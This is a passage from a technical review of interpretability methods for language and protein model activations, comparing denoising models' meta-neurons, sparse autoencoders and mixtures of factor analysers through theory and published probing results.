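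In this example, a strength of 1 means one standard deviation of the coordinate, because GLP training standardises every coordinate. The example leaves out the coordinate's other variation. If the coordinate carried only this feature, standardising would stretch the gap between "off" and "on" to about 10, and even noise of $t = 0.5$ would barely hide it. That case is unlikely because, under superposition, each coordinate carries many features.

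### What the noise level selects

A feature can also remain detectable under heavy noise if it affects many coordinates. Suppose the active feature adds 1 to each of $n$ coordinates, all with independent noise. The evidence from the coordinates adds up, so an active feature raises the log-odds by $n(1-t)^2/(2t^2)$ on average. At $t = 0.5$ this is $n/2$, so 10 coordinates are enough for a typical active feature to pass the 50% point, and with 50 coordinates it passes 99.8% of the time. At $t = 0.8$ it takes about 150 coordinates to reach the 50% point. The increase depends on the squared length of the feature's vector and not on its direction, because the noise is equally strong in every direction. Training a denoiser therefore doesn't favor features that line up with the host model's coordinates.

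So the noise level determines which features are worth representing. Under heavy noise, the network can recover only common or strong features, and as the noise decreases it can add weaker and rarer ones. It uses the same weights at all noise levels, but its hidden values depend on $t$, so the choice of $t$ affects what a researcher will find in them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, work this out for data with several classes. In their model, each class has its own low-dimensional subspace, where most of its variation lies, and every example also has small variation of size $\delta$ in the subspaces of the other classes. This stands for details that are irrelevant to the class, such as the background of a photograph. The best denoiser estimates the probability of each class, which makes it a version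 of the threshold detector for several classes, and then shrinks the two kinds of variation by different factors:

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \xi = \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ applies to the class's own subspace and $\xi$ to the details. Li and colleagues add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ without shrinking the data, which corresponds to $\sigma = t/(1-t)$ in a GLP. With $\delta = 0.3$, when the noisy input clearly identifies the class, the denoiser keeps 99% of the class variation and 88% of the details at $t = 0.1$, but only 50% and 8% at $t = 0.5$.

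More noise therefore gives a purer representation of the class, until there is so much noise that the class becomes uncertain. Li and colleagues prove that the quality of the representation peaks at an intermediate noise level, and they find the same peak in diffusion models trained on real images. They also find that the peak gradually disappears as a model starts to memorise its training images. A GLP sees each activation only once, so it has little chance to memorise and should also show this peak. The noise level at which the peak occurs should depend on the concept.

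Luo and colleagues found that better and worse GLPs differ more clearly in probing tests when the input is noisier. They suggest that this is because noisy inputs require the GLP to "identify and retain the underlying semantic concepts". The threshold example supports part of this, since a linear filter can't recover a rare feature well. But in the same example, a detector can help most at low noise, so more noise doesn't always increase the need for concepts.

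### From the output to the hidden units

All of these results concern what the network outputs. The loss depends on the hidden units only through the output, so two networks that compute the same output in different ways have the same loss. Suppose one network has two hidden units with values $a$ and $b$, each tracking one feature, and a second network has units with values $a+b$ and $a-b$. The second network's next layer can recover $a$ as half their sum and $b$ as half their difference, so both networks can have the same loss even though neither unit in the second one tracks a single feature.

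An SAE's sparsity penalty does distinguish the two networks. If the first feature is active at strength 2 and the other is absent, the activation strengths add up to 2 in the first network and 4 in the second. Nothing in flow matching does this. If a GLP puts one concept in one hidden unit, the cause must be the architecture or how training happens to proceed.

The most plausible cause is the elementwise nonlinearity. A meta-neuron depends on its block's input only through two dot products, and a threshold detector depends on only one. The first block can therefore build a detector from a few units that all respond to the feature's direction. A single unit can't compute the sum of two detectors with unrelated directions, so in this respect $a$ is easier to produce than $a+b$. A single unit doesn't match a detector exactly either, because a detector levels off at 1 while SiLU keeps rising,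 and copying the detector's shape takes at least two units. This mismatch needn't lower the unit's AUC, which depends only on the order of the values.

The argument is weaker for later blocks, because their inputs already contain sums of what earlier blocks wrote. The superposition hypothesis raises another objection. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues also had an elementwise nonlinearity, yet they stored five features in two dimensions. If a language model has more features than a GLP has hidden units, the GLP should have polysemantic units for the same reason the language model does. The biggest GLP for Llama1B has 96 times as many hidden units as the activation has coordinates, which reduces the need for superposition. But those units are spread over 24 sequential blocks, so many presumably serve intermediate steps.

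Limited width is another possible cause. A network too narrow to pass on all of its input has to discard some of it, and if it is trained to output clean data, it can discard the noise. Li and He show this with two-dimensional data embedded in a space of up to 512 dimensions. They train a five-layer network with 256 hidden units per layer to predict the clean data, the noise or the velocity. All three versions work when the space has two dimensions. The networks that predict noise or velocity struggle at 16 dimensions and fail completely at 512. The network that predicts clean data still works in both cases because it only has to keep the two dimensions that contain data.

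A GLP doesn't benefit from this effect, because it predicts the velocity and is wide enough to carry the noise. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that a good noise predictor is a good denoiser plus a residual connection, which copies the input past the network's layers. A GLP has residual connections, so its hidden units could in principle concentrate on the clean activation. But the best velocity contains the noisy input divided by $t$, and a plain copy has the same weight at every noise level. Some hidden units probably have to supply the factor of $1/t$, and those units would carry noise as well as content.

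How much this matters in practice is unclear. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) argues that the ideal solution is the same for each prediction target if the loss weights match, so the target affects only how a network of limited size uses its capacity. *Training Flow Matching* (2026) finds that the choice between predicting clean data and velocity depends on more than whether the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Narrowing the network may not help either, because it would remove noise from the hidden units but also encourage superposition by leaving fewer units for the same number of features. Both explanations for single-concept units are still conjectures. One could test them by training GLPs of several widths to predict the clean activation and running the same probes on them.

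### Evidence from image models

Image researchers have studied the hidden layers of diffusion models for longer. By 2023, Xiang and colleagues had used them to classify images, and Tang and colleagues had used them to match corresponding parts of different images. That year, Grace Luo, Trevor Darrell and others trained a network to combine features from several layers and noise levels for the same matching task. Luo and Darrell later worked on GLP. These studies are the main precedent for reading features out of a GLP.

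*Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen et al., 2024) gradually simplifies a diffusion model until it is close to a classical denoising autoencoder, and finds that only a few of the modern components are critical for good representations. This suggests that learning good representations depends more on removing noise than on generating convincing images, so the weak evidence about the quality of GLP samples is less of a concern when GLPs are used as feature extractors.

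Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, in *Revelio*, give a more detailed picture of what the layers contain. They run photographs through existing image generators with an empty text prompt, record the values in one layer at a chosen noise step, and train a small classifier on them. The steps run from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise). On a set of cat and dog photographs labelled by breed, the accuracies were as follows:

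| Image generator | Layer | Accuracy at step 25 | Accuracy at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bottleneck (the narrowest layer) | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Second decoder block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| DiT (a transformer) | Block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT | Block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Bottleneck | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Second decoder block | 84.1% | 76.1% |

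Accuracy depends heavily on the layer. In Stable Diffusion, the decoder block is almost 19 percentage points more accurate than the bottleneck at the same noise step, but accuracy drops sharply in later blocks. Kim and colleagues suggest that these later blocks are closer to the task of reconstructing pixels. The same could be true of a GLP, whose last blocks have to produce a velocity, which is a reason to search all blocks for meta-neurons.

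The best noise level depends on the task, as the theory would suggest. Telling breeds apart requires fine detail, and accuracy is highest with little noise. On Caltech-101, which has broad categories such as ships and elephants, intermediate noise works better. Kim and colleagues propose that the extra noise makes the features more general but say this needs further study. The analysis by Li and colleagues offers an explanation, since noise removes the details that don't matter for a broad category before it removes the category itself.

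On photographs of aircraft labelled by model, the classifier reached 65% accuracy, compared with 43% for OpenCLIP, a large network trained to match images with captions. The comparison is unfair to OpenCLIP, which had no training on the aircraft labels. The classifier also has about 40 million parameters, so much of the accuracy may come from the classifier rather than the diffusion features. Its accuracy shows that a layer contains information about the aircraft model, but not that the information is in a simple form, let alone in a single unit.

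Kim and colleagues doubt that single units are useful. They consider it "not viable" to identify interpretable components directly from a layer's activations, so they train SAEs on those activations, with 32 active features per image. The resulting features respond to individual breeds, to grass in the background or to animals photographed in similar positions. They thus assume that a diffusion model's hidden layers need a second network to explain them, as Luo and colleagues do for a language model's.

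This is only moderate evidence against the idea that denoising by itself puts concepts in single units. Kim and colleagues justify using SAEs by the complexity of the models and don't report a comparison of the raw units with the SAE features. Image generators also process a grid of positions, and the SAEs use averages over that grid, while a GLP processes one vector at a time.

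## What does each method assume about activations?

An SAE's weighted sum represents a concept faithfully only if the concept is a direction, concepts combine by addition, few are present at once, a single layer of dot products can detect them, and the dictionary is a suitable size. Each condition fails to some extent in language models, with different consequences.

### Directions, circles and layers

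A direction suits a concept that is either absent or present to some degree, because one number can describe it. Some concepts need more than one number. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a cluster of SAE features in GPT-2 that traces out a circle for the names of the weekdays.

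Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four features pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct any point on it exactly. The point at 30 degrees, for example, is 0.87 times "right" plus 0.5 times "up". None of the four corresponds to a day. Seven features, one per day, also give an exact reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty is lower because the strengths add up to 1 instead of as much as 1.41. These features are readable, but the SAE's output doesn't indicate that they belong together or that Sunday follows Saturday. A researcher has to work that out afterwards by comparing the directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this as capturing a curved concept from outside, through a group of directions whose span contains it. It also describes an alternative, which treats concepts as points and rebuilds an activation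 from nearby landmarks.

Other concepts may not fit into any small set of directions. In synthetic recurrent networks, Csordás and colleagues (2024) found "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains. In the simplest layered arrangement, one concept puts an activation at distance 1 along a line and another puts it at distance 2. No single ReLU feature can be active at 1 and inactive at both 0 and 2, so the first concept has no feature of its own.

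An SAE's assumptions depend on its type. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs work for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, while TopK SAEs work for concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. The formulas make this plausible. A ReLU feature is active wherever $w \cdot h + b > 0$, which is one side of a flat boundary, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. TopK only compares dot products with each other, so doubling an activation, measured from the offset, doubles them all and selects the same features. It also gives every token $k$ features, however simple or complicated the token is.

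### What the sum leaves out

If activations were sums of directions plus random noise, the error of a good SAE should be hard to predict. Engels and colleagues tested this with 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using SAEs already published for those models. They fitted a linear regression to predict an SAE's error vector from the activation. On held-out activations, it explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. An SAE therefore mostly fails to learn whole regions of directions. Small and large SAEs also make errors on much the same tokens.

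The part of the error that the regression can't predict may be a more serious problem. In middle layers it stays about constant as the dictionary grows, if the number of active features per token stays the same. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. They conclude that the unpredictable part probably contains fewer undiscovered features, in which case a larger dictionary wouldn't remove it. Each part of the error, including this one, increases the host model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

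A second test by the same group gives some support to additivity. Suppose that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular unit directions $d_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and that each feature is either off or at a typical strength $c_i$. Then $a_i^2 = c_i a_i$ and $a_i \approx d_i \cdot h$, so

$$\lVert h \rVert^2 \approx \sum_i a_i^2 \approx \Big(\sum_i c_i d_i\Big) \cdot h,$$

which is linear in $h$. In the data, a linear probe predicts the squared length of an activation almost perfectly, and it does noticeably worse for the unpredictable part of the SAE error. The test is weak, though. An activation that consists of a large constant vector and a small variable one would pass it too, whatever the structure of the variable part.

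The shallow encoder causes only a small part of the error. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, which searches for the best few directions for each activation separately. With the same dictionary and the same number of active features, the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the unpredictable error hardly changed. The dictionary had been trained with a shallow encoder, though, so training a dictionary and a stronger encoder together might still help.

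Luo and colleagues suggest that SAE reconstructions harm the host model because they fall off the activation manifold. Gurnee (2024) found that these reconstructions raise the host's loss more than random changes of the same size. But in follow-up work that Engels and colleagues cite, the gap disappeared when the reconstructions were compared with changes along the difference between two real activations. The simplest reading is that SAE errors lie in directions the host model uses. If so, some of the damage comes from lost information and would occur even if the reconstruction stayed on the manifold.

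### Sparsity and absorption

The sparsity penalty can produce wrong features even when every concept is a direction and few are active. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four features on artificial data made from four perpendicular directions. The first was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the second occurred only together with the first, as a token can be the word "short" only if it starts with S, the SAE learned one feature that was active only when the first direction occurred without the second, and another whose direction was the sum of both.

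The sum of two perpendicular unit directions has length $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, so one unit-length feature pointing along that sum can represent both concepts at strength 1.41, while two separate features need a total strength of 2.

| Input | Share of inputs | Strengths with separate features | Strengths after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S, not "short" | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 5% | 1 + 1 | 1.41 |
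| Average penalty (in units of $\lambda$) | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both versions reconstruct the input perfectly, and the second has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption". Someone looking at the strongest examples of the first feature would label it "starts with S" and not notice that it misses one case in five. As a 1-D probe, it would have an AUC of 0.90, even though the activation contains the concept unambiguously.

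The same thing happens in language models. Chanin and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, using the task of identifying a token's first letter. In one SAE for layer 3, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" is inactive on "short", while a different feature for the word "short" is active. This feature points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature, but is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After its "starts with S" component was removed, switching off the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases in which a single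 feature completely replaces the main one.

Absorption becomes more frequent as dictionaries get wider and fewer features are active. With few active features, the best first-letter feature is usually right when it is active but misses many cases. Allowing more active features lets it catch most cases but causes false alarms. The best balance was at 25 to 50 active features per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as ideal values, since they differ from letter to letter. No SAE matched a linear probe trained on the whole activation.

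### Dictionary size and random seeds

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would converge on the host model's true features. Larger dictionaries do have features for new concepts, and Templeton and colleagues observe that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary must be to have a feature for it. But features also split into more specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case L and another for upper-case L. A single feature for both cases would also be valid, and either level of detail may be useful.

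Leask and colleagues tested this hope with eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from one SAE into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding features without a close match tended to improve the smaller SAE, so it had been missing information. Adding features with a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice.

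Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. If the data contain three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can instead have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active. Absorption also reduces the number of active features, but here the concepts needn't depend on each other. To find out how common this is, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explain 55% of the variance of the original directions, so the large SAE's features are not just combinations of simpler ones.

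Even at a fixed size, the dictionary an SAE learns depends on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data, changing only the starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than ReLU SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

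Part of this instability is less worrying than it sounds. In the weekday example, rotating the four directions together by any angle keeps the reconstruction exact, so two training runs could find the same plane for the circle but share no features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reproduce this effect in artificial data. In real SAEs, they find that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms of words.

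### The case for sparsity

A large part of an activation may still be a sparse sum. When the artificial features in the absorption study were independent, the SAE found them without labels. The features Templeton and colleagues found also generalise in ways that SAE training doesn't reward. Many respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text, and changing them alters the host model's behaviour in the expected way. This is hard to explain unless the host model uses their directions.

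The evidence for sparsity depends on how well short lists of active features rebuild the activation and whether they generalise. Short lists alone are not evidence, because the training procedure produces them from any data. Results on reconstruction are mixed. Templeton and colleagues explained most of the variance, but about 65% of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Sparsity is therefore a partly successful hypothesis. It is also convenient, because a person can read a list of 50 features but not a vector of 4,096 numbers.

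### What a denoising model assumes

The claim by Luo and colleagues that a GLP needs no structural assumptions is nearly right if it is about which distributions a GLP can learn. A best denoiser exists for every distribution, whether its concepts are directions, circles or layers. If clean activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a plane, for example, the best estimate of the clean activation lies in the same direction from the centre as the noisy one, at the distance

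$$\frac{I_1(\kappa)}{I_0(\kappa)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-t)\,\lVert z_t \rVert}{t^2},$$

where $I_0$ and $I_1$ are Bessel functions. For a noisy point 0.9 from the centre at $t = 0.1$, the distance is 0.994, almost on the circle. For one 0.5 from the centre at $t = 0.5$, it is 0.45, because the noise has made the angle uncertain. A network can learn this function without dividing the circle into separate features.

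The training recipe still makes some distributions easier to learn than others. One reason is that it standardises each coordinate separately and then adds equally strong noise to all of them. For example, suppose one coordinate carries only a feature that adds 1 on 1% of tokens, so its standard deviation is about 0.1, and a second carries unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 10. After standardisation, the feature has a length of 10, and the earlier formula for the log-odds implies that a typical active case stays recognisable up to a noise level of $t \approx 0.77$. Rotating the two coordinates by 45 degrees gives each new coordinate a standard deviation of about 7. The feature's length after standardisation is then only 0.14, and the noise hides it above $t \approx 0.04$. The network can therefore learn about the feature from only about 4% of training steps, compared with 77%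 before the rotation.

Such a rotation needn't affect the host model's behaviour, so the difference comes from the recipe, not the host. SAEs don't necessarily have the same problem. Templeton and colleagues multiply all activations by a single number, which treats every direction alike, so a rotation doesn't change the SAE's loss. Such an SAE assumes less than a GLP in this respect.

In their usual form, both methods also work on one token and one layer at a time. They can therefore miss a concept represented across several layers. Hinjos and Urcelay list the restriction to one layer among the limits of their study.

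The gated MLP adds a bias toward functions built from products of two dot products. With enough units, this rules out few functions, but a network of limited size will learn some functions sooner than others. Luo and colleagues point out that the denoising objective works with any architecture, so this bias is easy to change.

### Reading the hidden units

These are all weak assumptions about the distribution. Researchers make a much stronger one when they look for a concept in a single meta-neuron, since the denoising loss doesn't reward representing it there. SAE users also assume one concept per unit, and absorption and the Einstein feature are cases where this assumption fails. But SAE training at least encourages units to represent single concepts.

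A failure of this assumption would also be harder to notice in a GLP. When an SAE can't represent something as a sparse sum, some of the failure shows up as reconstruction error, which anyone can measure without labels. A GLP's loss doesn't show whether its hidden units mix concepts. Detecting that requires a test with labelled concepts, which covers only the concepts that were labelled.

A GLP needs no sparsity penalty, but the reasons for expecting its meta-neurons to detect concepts still depend partly on sparsity, as the earlier example of a rare feature showed. Those reasons are strongest if activations contain rare, separate features, as SAE researchers suppose.

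An SAE's stronger assumptions let it describe an activation as a sum of features. In the example from the beginning, "baseball at 2, past tense at 3" accounts for the whole activation apart from a known error. A researcher can subtract the baseball term and see what the host model does without it. In a GLP, the hidden values pass through as many as 24 blocks to produce a velocity, so no group of meta-neurons sums to the activation. A probe may show that one meta-neuron tracks baseball, but not how much of the activation is about baseball or what else the activation contains.

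### Mixtures of factor analysers

Generative models can also have explicit parts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit mixtures of factor analysers (MFAs) to activations. An MFA divides activation space into $K$ regions. Each has a centre $\mu_k$ and a few directions, the columns of a matrix $W_k$, along which activations in that region vary most. An activation in region $k$ is

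$$h = \mu_k + W_k v + e,$$

where $v$ holds its position along those directions and $e$ is noise that is independent in each coordinate. Both follow normal distributions, so the density of all activations is a weighted sum of $K$ normal distributions:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(h \mid \mu_k,\; W_k W_k^\top + \Psi\big).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of activations in region $k$ and $\Psi$ is the noise covariance. Training maximises the probability of the observed activations. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new activation belongs to each region.

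An MFA covers a curved concept with flat patches. On a circle, eight evenly spaced patches stray from the curve by at most 8% of the radius, and 16 patches reduce this to 2%. The patches are centred on points rather than directions, so an MFA is close to the landmark-based alternative. The directions within a region are less meaningful individually, because any rotation of them fits the data equally well. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the whole subspace instead of its axes. This avoids the kind of arbitrariness that makes SAE features depend on the seed.

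The researchers trained 12 MFAs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each MFA has about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with 10 directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations. The largest for Llama have roughly 1.4 billion parameters, comparable to a mid-sized GLP. Some regions are broad, such as one for film and fiction genres, while others are narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose directions separate sports leagues from government committees. Of the 670 regions they checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three, so a concept such as emotion often extends over several regions.

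Shafran and colleagues compared MFAs with public SAEs by splitting activations into parts and measuring what share of the total length came from parts that made sense in context. The share was 96% for MFAs and 29% for SAEs, but these figures overstate the difference. An MFA splits each activation into only two parts, a centre and an offset from it. The centre includes the layer's average activation, which an SAE puts in a bias term that the formula doesn't count. The judging also differed, since a language model checked SAE features against published descriptions, while people judged the MFA's offsets by comparing examples.

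A second comparison uses a benchmark in which each method must find the part of an activation that holds a given variable, such as the continent a place is in. The score measures how reliably editing that part changes the model's answers as intended. The last column shows DAS, a method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

| Host model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
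| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Position of the answer in a multiple-choice list | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
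| Llama-3.1-8B | Position of the answer in a multiple-choice list | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE in all eight rows, which is better evidence than the 96% figure because the test changes the host model's behaviour. On Gemma, the centres alone were enough for the three geographical variables. For the multiple-choice variable, the score fell from 80 to 39 without the directions inside the regions, so both parts of the MFA are useful. However, the MFA had an advantage because Shafran and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own training data. They took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's creators, whose SAEs were probably general-purpose.

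An MFA could also provide a baseline that GLPs still lack. Because an MFA is a mixture of normal distributions, its best denoiser has an exact formula. It applies each region's linear denoiser to the noisy activation and averages the results, each weighted by the probability that the activation came from that region. This would make the MFA's flow-matching loss on the Llama activations straightforward to estimate. If a GLP's loss were not clearly lower, the MFA's few thousand flat regions would describe the activations about as well as a deep network does, and in a form that people can read.

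## Do single units of a denoising model track concepts better than SAE features?

On two Llama models and two ESM-2 models, the best meta-neuron for a yes-or-no concept is on average a better detector than the best SAE feature. Meta-neurons also outperform the host model's own neurons, but by a smaller margin on three of the four hosts. For continuous properties of proteins, such as electric charge, the result depends on the host.

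### From an activation to a score

Luo and colleagues test one yes-or-no task at a time. Each task is a set of texts with labels, for example for whether an athlete plays baseball. The procedure for a GLP is as follows:

1. Run each text through the host model and take the activation of its last token.
2. Standardise the activation and mix it with random noise at level $t$, as in training. The main comparison uses $t = 0.1$.
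3. Run the GLP once on the mixture and record every meta-neuron in every block. This gives 196,608 values per text for Llama1B and $6 \times 16{,}384 = 98{,}304$ for Llama8B.
4. Average each meta-neuron over the training texts that have the concept and over those that don't. Keep the 512 meta-neurons with the largest difference between the two averages.
5. Fit a 1-D logistic probe to each of the 512.
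6. Choose the one with the highest AUC on a separate set of validation texts, and report its AUC on test texts.

The other kinds of unit go through steps 4 to 6 in the same way.

The GLP has learned to process noisy inputs, so noise can be added to an activation before reading it. At $t = 0$ there would be no noise to remove, and the best prediction of the velocity would be the activation with its sign reversed, which requires no knowledge of what activations look like. Adding noise makes the read-out slightly random, because the same text gives a different value with each draw of noise. This matters little at $t = 0.1$, where the signal in a standardised coordinate has 81 times the variance of the noise.

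A meta-neuron's value is the product of a gate and a second dot product. If a text about baseball gives a gate input of 2 and a second dot product of 1.5, the value is $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) \times 1.5 \approx 2.64$. If a text about cooking gives a gate input of −1 and the same second dot product, the value is about −0.40. This unit would rank the baseball text higher, as a good baseball detector should.

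The score depends only on how the probe ranks the texts. The output of a 1-D logistic probe rises with the unit's value if the weight $w$ is positive and falls if $w$ is negative, so the probe's AUC is either the unit's own AUC or one minus it. Luo and colleagues tune the probe's regularisation, a penalty on large weights, over six settings, but this can't change the ranking as long as $w$ keeps its sign and isn't zero. The procedure is in effect a search for one unit and one sign per task.

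The shortlist in step 4 is cruder because it ignores how much a unit varies within each class. Suppose the class averages differ by 3 for unit A and by 0.5 for unit B, with standard deviations within each class of 10 and 0.2. If the values follow normal distributions, A has an AUC of 0.58 and B has one of 0.96, yet A ranks higher on the shortlist. To check whether this matters, Luo and colleagues also fitted probes to every coordinate of the layer output and every MLP neuron of the host. The average scores matched those from the shortlists to two decimal places. They report no such check for GLPs or SAEs, whose shortlists leave out a much larger share of the units. For the larger GLP, the 512 shortlisted units are 0.26% of the total. A full search could find better units for either method, so the published scores may be somewhat too low for both.

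### Results on Llama

The 113 tasks, from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), cover subjects including language understanding, geography, public figures, biology, and mathematics. Luo and colleagues compare meta-neurons with SAE features, the coordinates of the layer's output, and the neurons of the MLP just before that output.

| Host model | Kind of unit | Number available | Average test AUC | 95% interval |
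|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama1B | SAE feature | 16,384 | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Llama1B | Layer output | 2,048 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Llama1B | MLP neuron | 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Llama1B | Meta-neuron | 196,608 | 0.84 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Llama8B | SAE feature | 131,072 | 0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Llama8B | Layer output | 4,096 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Llama8B | MLP neuron | 14,336 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama8B | Meta-neuron | 98,304 | 0.87 | 0.84–0.89 |

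One minus the AUC is the share of pairs that a unit puts in the wrong order, counting ties as half. For Llama1B that share is 30% with SAE features and 16% with meta-neurons, and for Llama8B it is 24% and 13%. Meta-neurons make a little over half as many errors as SAE features. The number of units alone doesn't explain the difference. The GLP for Llama1B has 12 times as many units as the SAE, but the GLP for Llama8B has a quarter fewer than its SAE and its units still make far fewer errors.

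The host's MLP neurons also beat the SAE, by 0.09 on Llama1B and 0.06 on Llama8B. That is more than half of the GLP's lead over the SAE on each host, and using them requires no second network. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model already separates concepts to some extent. MLP neurons are therefore the right baseline for someone who only wants single units that track concepts, and the GLP beats them by 0.05 on both hosts.

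The lead of meta-neurons over MLP neurons is probably real for tasks like these, even though their intervals overlap by about 0.01 on each host. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which recomputes the average on many random resamples, presumably of the tasks. If the two averages were independent, the intervals would imply a difference of about 0.05 ± 0.04. They are probably not independent, because a hard task is likely to be hard for both kinds of unit. Comparing them task by task should then give a narrower range. But the intervals don't cover the variation between training runs, and Luo and colleagues don't report how much a GLP's scores depend on its random seed.

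They also point out that the meta-neurons of the Llama1B GLP score higher than any raw unit of Llama8B, and suggest that training a GLP could replace using a larger language model when the aim is interpretable units. The evidence for this is thin, because the scores are 0.84 and 0.82, a difference well within the uncertainty.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also uses MLP neurons as a baseline for learned features. Transcoders are sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer, and the paper's subtitle calls many of their features "neurons in disguise". The study uses the same difference in averages to shortlist units in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, but it counts the positive and negative values of each neuron as two separate units. This makes sense because a neuron in a gated MLP can take large values of either sign, and the two signs may mean different things. Meta-neurons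 are products of the same form, so they can also take either sign. In the example above, changing the second dot product from 1.5 to −1.5 would turn 2.64 into −2.64. A meta-neuron whose response to a concept is sometimes large and positive and sometimes large and negative would seem useless when tested with a 1-D probe, so splitting by sign might find more good units.

### Results on ESM-2

Hinjos and Urcelay ran a similar test on proteins, with a few safeguards that the Llama study lacks. They used 110 annotations from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed database. Each annotation marks the amino acids that belong to, say, a zinc finger (a small fold held together by a zinc ion) or a site where the cell attaches a phosphate group. They fixed the list before running any probe. They left out labels for the type of amino acid, which are trivial to decode, and annotations that mark fewer than 500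 amino acids in the test data.

The negative examples for each annotation are amino acids from the same proteins as the positive ones. To score well on zinc fingers, a unit therefore has to be more active inside the zinc finger than elsewhere in the same proteins. If the negative examples came from other proteins, a unit could score well by being active throughout zinc-finger proteins, most of which bind DNA. Half of the evaluation proteins were used to choose and fit the probes, and the other half to test them.

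The second part of the test uses ten continuous properties of whole proteins, such as hydrophobicity (the tendency to avoid water), molecular weight and charge. Hinjos and Urcelay average each unit's activation over all amino acids in a protein and fit a straight line instead of a logistic curve. The score is Spearman's $\rho$, the correlation between two rankings, which is 1 if sorting the proteins by the unit gives the same order as sorting them by the property.

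| Test and host | Meta-neuron | SAE feature | MLP neuron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations, ESM-2 8M (AUC) | 0.903 (0.887–0.918) | 0.845 (0.826–0.865) | 0.877 (0.859–0.894) | 0.833 (0.815–0.850) |
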